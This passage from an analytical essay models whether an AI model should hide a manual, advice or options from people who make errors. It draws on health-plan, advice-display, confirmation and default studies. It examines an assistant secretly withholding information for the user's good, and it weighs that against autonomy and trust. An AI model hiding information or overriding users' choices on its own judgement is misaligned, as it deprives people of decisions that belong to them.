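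Bhargava (2015) presented similar evidence in a talk about his research with Loewenstein and Sydnor. Many employees choose dominated health plans, which leave them worse off however much care they need. For example, a plan might charge an extra $500 in premiums to lower the deductible by $400. In one experiment, most people still chose a dominated plan from a simple menu of four that differed only in deductible and price. A complicated menu made some difference, but the bigger problem was that most people couldn't compare the plans' value. They seemed to choose by how healthy they felt and how much risk they could tolerate, which suggests they followed a misguided rule rather than making random errors.

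Advice has not worked well as a substitute for a shorter menu. In *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets*, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) ran a randomised trial of software that recommended plans. The software had little effect, largely because people avoided the recommendations. In their later paper, they calculate that a well-chosen shorter menu saves employees more than the best available information would. One reason is that people who stay in their old plan out of habit don't act on new information, but they can't stay in a plan the district has dropped.

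All of these results depend on counting the choice of a more expensive plan as a mistake, and economists disagree about how far that is justified. In a debate over Medicare drug plans, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) and Abaluck and Gruber showed that the size of the apparent mistakes depends on how the analysis treats plan features that the model leaves out. If people value those features, some of the apparent mistakes reflect their preferences. The case for shorter menus is strongest when plans are dominated or differ only in price and coverage, because preferences can then explain less of the apparent error.

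### Showing advice selectively

An assistant can also keep all the options open and withhold its own advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a system to decide when to show people a classifier's opinion. The system estimates how often people would get a case wrong with and without the advice, and shows the advice where it would reduce errors the most. It can also work within a limit on how often it shows advice.

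They first tested the system on answers from earlier experiments, in which some people had judged each case alone and others had judged it with advice. One task was to spot fraudulent emails, and the other used the same kind of blurry images as the shortlist study. For each case, the researchers counted the answers that people had given under whichever condition the system chose:

| Task | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice on every case | Best accuracy with selective advice |
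|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81% |
| Images | 77% | 85% | 86% |

Advice made people slightly less accurate on emails. The best policies capped advice at 30% of emails and 90% of images, but they beat the better of the two simple policies by only one or two percentage points. The true gain could be larger or smaller, because the email test used just 200 emails and the researchers' confidence intervals reflect only the randomness in training the system.

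The system did better than a rule that showed advice when the classifier was least certain. That rule can identify hard cases but not whether advice will help with them, so it kept showing advice on emails even when people were better off without it.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with 545 people, who each judged 20 cases. For some people the system chose when to show advice, and others asked for it when they wanted it, with a limit of either six or 14 cases. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the system chose and 77% when they chose for themselves. On emails the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. Nobody received advice on every case or on none, so the studies compare who decides when advice appears but don't test whether withholding it helps.

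People were also less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. On emails, they followed advice 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% of the time when they hadn't. As with the shortlists, people lost some of the benefit by disagreeing. Accuracy on emails was 82%, but it would have been 85% if the system had imposed the classifier's answer whenever it showed one.

Advice is withheld for a different reason than the manual is. The manual is never wrong, but the classifier sometimes is, and people can't always tell when. The system helps by predicting where its advice would mislead them, so the benefit comes from its knowledge of their weaknesses. Complexity can explain little of the benefit, since the advice on an email is a single label.

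### Withholding only the size of an advantage

An experiment testing the manual example would have to always tell people which option is better, but vary what they know about how much better it is. None of these experiments does this, and none compares a summary with the full document. In the image and email tasks, every correct answer counted the same, so there was no difference in stakes that could be hidden from people.

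One could test the idea by paying people to choose between two options whose values match those of the command flags. One group would be told which option is better, and a second would also be told by how much. A third group could get the first group's message padded to the length of the second's, to check whether length alone matters.

If people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, those who know the size of the advantage err on 27% of low-stakes choices, while those who don't know it err on 1.8%. About 30 such choices in each group would usually be enough to show that knowing the size increases errors. The overall benefit of withholding the size is only 0.066 per choice, so detecting it would take more than a thousand choices in each group. Online studies can easily collect that many, as the shortlist experiment collected more than 194,000 answers.

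The harder part would be finding a task where people know which option is better and still often choose the other one. Someone who reads that one option pays $1 and the other pays nothing will rarely pick the second. People do choose dominated health plans, but mainly because they don't realise the plans are dominated. A summary that named the better plan might help them a lot, and adding how much they would save probably wouldn't undo that benefit.

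## Ways to help an error-prone person without hiding anything

In the flags example, the assistant can only open the manual or the summary. A real assistant could also recommend a flag, offer both pages, ask the person to confirm her choice, or set a default. If one of these prevents as many mistakes as withholding the manual does, the assistant no longer has a reason to withhold it.

### Recommending, ordering and labelling

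A recommendation helps someone who doesn't know which option is better. The Boltzmann-rational human choosing between the two flags already knows, so a recommendation doesn't help her. It may well help a real person who has misread the manual or never opened it.

An assistant can also help a Boltzmann-rational human by telling her something she doesn't know, but this is better than hiding options only if she chooses accurately enough to use the information. In the product game, suppose the assistant has inspected two of the five products and tells her their second qualities. If she never errs, she picks the product with the highest total, counting each unknown quality as 0.5, and gets 1.40 on average. She would get 1.35 if the assistant hid the least promising product, and 1.33 with no help. If she chooses at random, the information doesn't help her and she gets 1.00, but she would get 1.21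 if the assistant hid four products.

The order of the options makes no difference under the Boltzmann formula, because the weights depend only on utilities, but order does affect what real people choose. The Oregon employees who switched health plans tended to pick one listed near their old plan, so listing the good plans near the old one would probably have helped some of them.

The effects of labels are harder to predict. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested fuel economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. They show that a label's benefit depends on how it changes the spread of people's errors as well as the average error. Suppose half of all shoppers overrate a drink by 1 and the rest judge it correctly. If the label affects only the second group, and makes them underrate the drink by 1, the average error falls to zero but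 everyone is wrong. Allcott and colleagues found that the labels reduced purchases of the targeted products but may have lowered welfare.

### The summary first, with the manual on request

An assistant can show the summary and put a link to the manual below it. This mainly helps people who get lost in long documents, since they can stop reading once they know enough.

The Boltzmann-rational human benefits too, but less than if the manual were unavailable. After reading the summary, she has three possible actions. The better flag is worth 4, the worse one 0, and opening the manual 3.862. At β = 1, their weights are 54.6, 1 and 47.6, so she opens the manual 46% of the time. Her expected utility is 3.898, about halfway between what she gets from the manual alone and from the summary alone. Keeping the manual available alongside the summary lowers her expected utility by 0.03.

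The link is worth much more when the details could change her decision. In the earlier example where flag 1 is worth 9 or −1, she opens the manual 59% of the time and gets 4.18, compared with 3.93 if she can't open it.

### Asking for confirmation

If a person may have given an order by mistake, the assistant can ask her to confirm it. Heitzig and Potham work out how often it should ask. In their example, she wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer at a constant rate ε. The robot acts only after she has given the same answer k times in a row, once as an order and k − 1 times as confirmation. If her answers don't all match, the round starts again. Each answer takes one time step, and each step multiplies the value of reaching her goal by a discount factor γ. Her ability to reach the goal is then

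C = γ^k × (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k × q),

where q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k is the probability that a round ends in disagreement. With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives:

| Confirmations requested | Rounds ending in disagreement | Final outcome wrong | Average time steps | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
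| 3 | 34% | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The robot should therefore ask once. A second request would prevent most of the remaining mistakes, but only 1.2% of outcomes are still wrong after the first. It would also give her another chance to reject a correct order by accident, and the extra 1.7 steps would burden her more than the added accuracy would help.

As a person's error rate rises, the robot should at first ask her more times and then fewer. It should ask twice if she errs 30% of the time, once if she errs 48% of the time, and not at all if she errs 50% of the time, because her answers then carry no information.

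Whether confirmation helps a Boltzmann-rational human depends on how far ahead she looks. If she treats every answer as final, and if we ignore the delay, two matching answers have the same effect as doubling β. At β = 1, one confirmation raises the value of the manual from 3.862 to 3.940, which is more than the summary is worth without confirmation. But it also raises the value of the summary, to 3.999, so the assistant still has a reason to withhold the manual.

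In Emmons and colleagues' model, however, she takes the future into account. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, β = 1, and delay carries no penalty. Let V be the value she expects at the start of a round. Confirming is worth 1 after a correct order and 0 after a wrong one, while starting again is worth V in either case. Applying the Boltzmann formula at each step and solving for V gives 0.72, slightly less than the 0.73 she gets without confirmation. She chooses less carefully the first time because she can correct a mistake later, and she often fails to confirm a correct order because starting again seems almost as good.

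Real people may also stop paying attention if they are asked too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the programming assistant's requests to run commands, though most of these commands are probably safe and routine. Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Heitzig and Potham's formula assumes that a person's error rate stays the same however often the robot asks, so it probably understates the harm from too many requests. An assistant would do better to save its requests for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

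### Defaults and settings

A default helps people who choose carelessly or don't choose at all. Manski and Sheshinski describe a model by the economists Goldin and Reck in which people act as though every option except the default had an extra cost. Adding this to the Boltzmann formula shows how a default would affect someone with β = 1 and options worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the extra cost is 1:

| What the assistant does | It picks the best option | It picks the middle option by mistake |
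|---|---|---|
| Sets a default | 1.802 | 1.405 |
| Removes the other options | 2 | 1 |

With no intervention, she gets 1.575. A good default gives about half the benefit of removing the other options, and a bad one does less than a third of the harm. However, part of the extra penalty may be real, such as the time it takes to change a setting. If all of it is real, the gain from a good default falls from 0.227 to 0.07.

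The assistant could also let her decide how much it filters. The wildfire game had a control that could do this, although the researchers set it themselves. But a Boltzmann-rational human also makes mistakes when choosing how much to filter. If she can choose between the full menu and a menu with only its best option, she picks the shorter menu 60% of the time at β = 1, but only 52% at β = 0.1, where she needs it most.

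If one filter setting applies to her next 100 choices, the stakes are 100 times as high and she almost always picks the shorter menu, even at β = 0.1. Someone with a constant error rate would gain nothing from this bundling. A person who doesn't realise she makes mistakes would see no reason to turn the filter on.

### Disclosure and override

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future AI systems could tell users when they interfere with observations and let users override the interference. They leave this idea to future work and do not design or test it.

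In the flags example, disclosure wouldn't reduce the benefit of withholding the manual. The person already knows that the assistant always opens the summary, so she would learn nothing new from a notice that the summary leaves out some figures, and she would choose the same way. An assistant therefore can't justify secrecy by arguing that the filter would stop working if she knew about it.

Real users rarely know an assistant's policy, so disclosing it could prevent mistakes like the one in the logging example, where someone took a blank screen to mean success. Disclosure does not prevent random mistakes. An override reduces the benefit of filtering, as the link to the manual did, because a user will sometimes use it when she would do better not to. But it also protects her if the assistant has misjudged her β or mistaken her tastes for errors.

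### When the assistant doesn't know how people err

Minimax regret is one of the rules that Manski and Sheshinski suggest for this situation. It compares policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available alternative. The planner works out each policy's largest possible regret and picks the policy with the smallest one. In Manski (2026), *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the rule lets policymakers act on several credible climate models without deciding which one is right.

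Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%. The planner can give everyone A or let patients choose, but doesn't know how they err or how many would respond to both. If everyone responds to at least one treatment and chooses correctly, free choice cures 100%. At worst, it cures only 10%, because at least that many must respond to both. The largest regrets are:

- 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for giving everyone A
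- 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for free choice

The planner should therefore give everyone A. Suppose the planner also knows that patients do at least as well as they would by choosing at random. Free choice then cures at least 55%, so its largest regret falls to 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the planner should let patients choose instead.

The same rule favours showing the manual in the flags example. If the noise consists of mistakes and β could be any value from 0.25 upwards, showing the manual loses at most 0.086 compared with showing the summary, while showing the summary can lose 0.339 compared with showing the manual. The rule doesn't depend on how likely each β is, so an assistant with good evidence about the person should use that evidence instead. The result also depends on which possibilities the assistant considers, and a far-fetched one can determine it.

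### Whether hiding options is disrespectful

One can object to filtering even when it raises a person's expected utility. Manski and Sheshinski quote John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may coerce people only to protect others, never just for their own good. On this view, an assistant that removes a person's options for her own good takes over a decision that belongs to her, even if she gains 0.425 by it.

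A common reply is that an assistant has to select something whenever it displays information. Nobody wants to read every web page it finds, and any list has to put one item first. An assistant that refused to select would be useless, so leaving things out can't be disrespectful in itself.

That reply defends summaries and rankings better than it defends filtering. An assistant may leave out a detail because it seems irrelevant, or because it predicts that she would misuse it. In the second case, it treats her judgement as an obstacle. It also matters whether she can still get the detail. A summary that links to the manual is just as selective at first as one that doesn't, but it leaves her the final decision about what to read. Mill's objection is also much weaker if she chose to turn on the filter and can turn it off.

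Manski and Sheshinski also cite Camerer and colleagues (2003), who favour rules that greatly help people who make errors and do little or no harm to those who don't. Withholding the manual passes this test in the flags example, because a perfect chooser gets 4 with either page. She might still resent it, so the test doesn't fully capture Mill's worry.

### What the shared reward leaves out

In an assistance game, the assistant optimizes only what the reward function includes. The flags example counts only the value of the flag she picks, so hiding information carries no penalty of its own. Economists have found the same problem in evaluations of real interventions. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of others. The reports raised welfare overall, but the usual evaluation methods overstated the gains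 because they ignored significant costs to recipients.

A designer could make the assistant count the value a person places on autonomy. If having the full menu of 2, 1 and 0 is worth more than 0.425 to her, the assistant will leave the menu alone. For the manual, the threshold is 0.066. But the assistant would still filter whenever the benefit exceeded the value of autonomy. Someone who agrees with Mill would want a rule against filtering without consent, whatever the benefit.

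The basic model also leaves out learning from mistakes, because it keeps β fixed. Suppose that making ten choices from the full menu would raise her β from 1 to 2. She loses at most 10 × 0.425 = 4.25 during this practice, compared with having only the best option. Afterwards, she gets 1.851 instead of 1.575 whenever she has to choose without help, so she has made up the loss after 16 such choices. An assistant that expects to be always available has no reason to count this benefit. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan for the possibility that it will stop working, which would discourage it from making people too dependent on it.

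The third omission is trust. In the flags example, she can't stop using the assistant, and she knows its policy from the start. A real user may stop using an assistant that she discovers has been keeping the manual from her. With the manual, the assistant's help is worth 1.86 per choice to her, because without help she would get only 2 by guessing. If withholding the manual once carries a 2% risk that she will make her next two choices without help, the expected loss is 0.02 × 2 × 1.86 = 0.074, which is more than the 0.066 she gains from the withholding.
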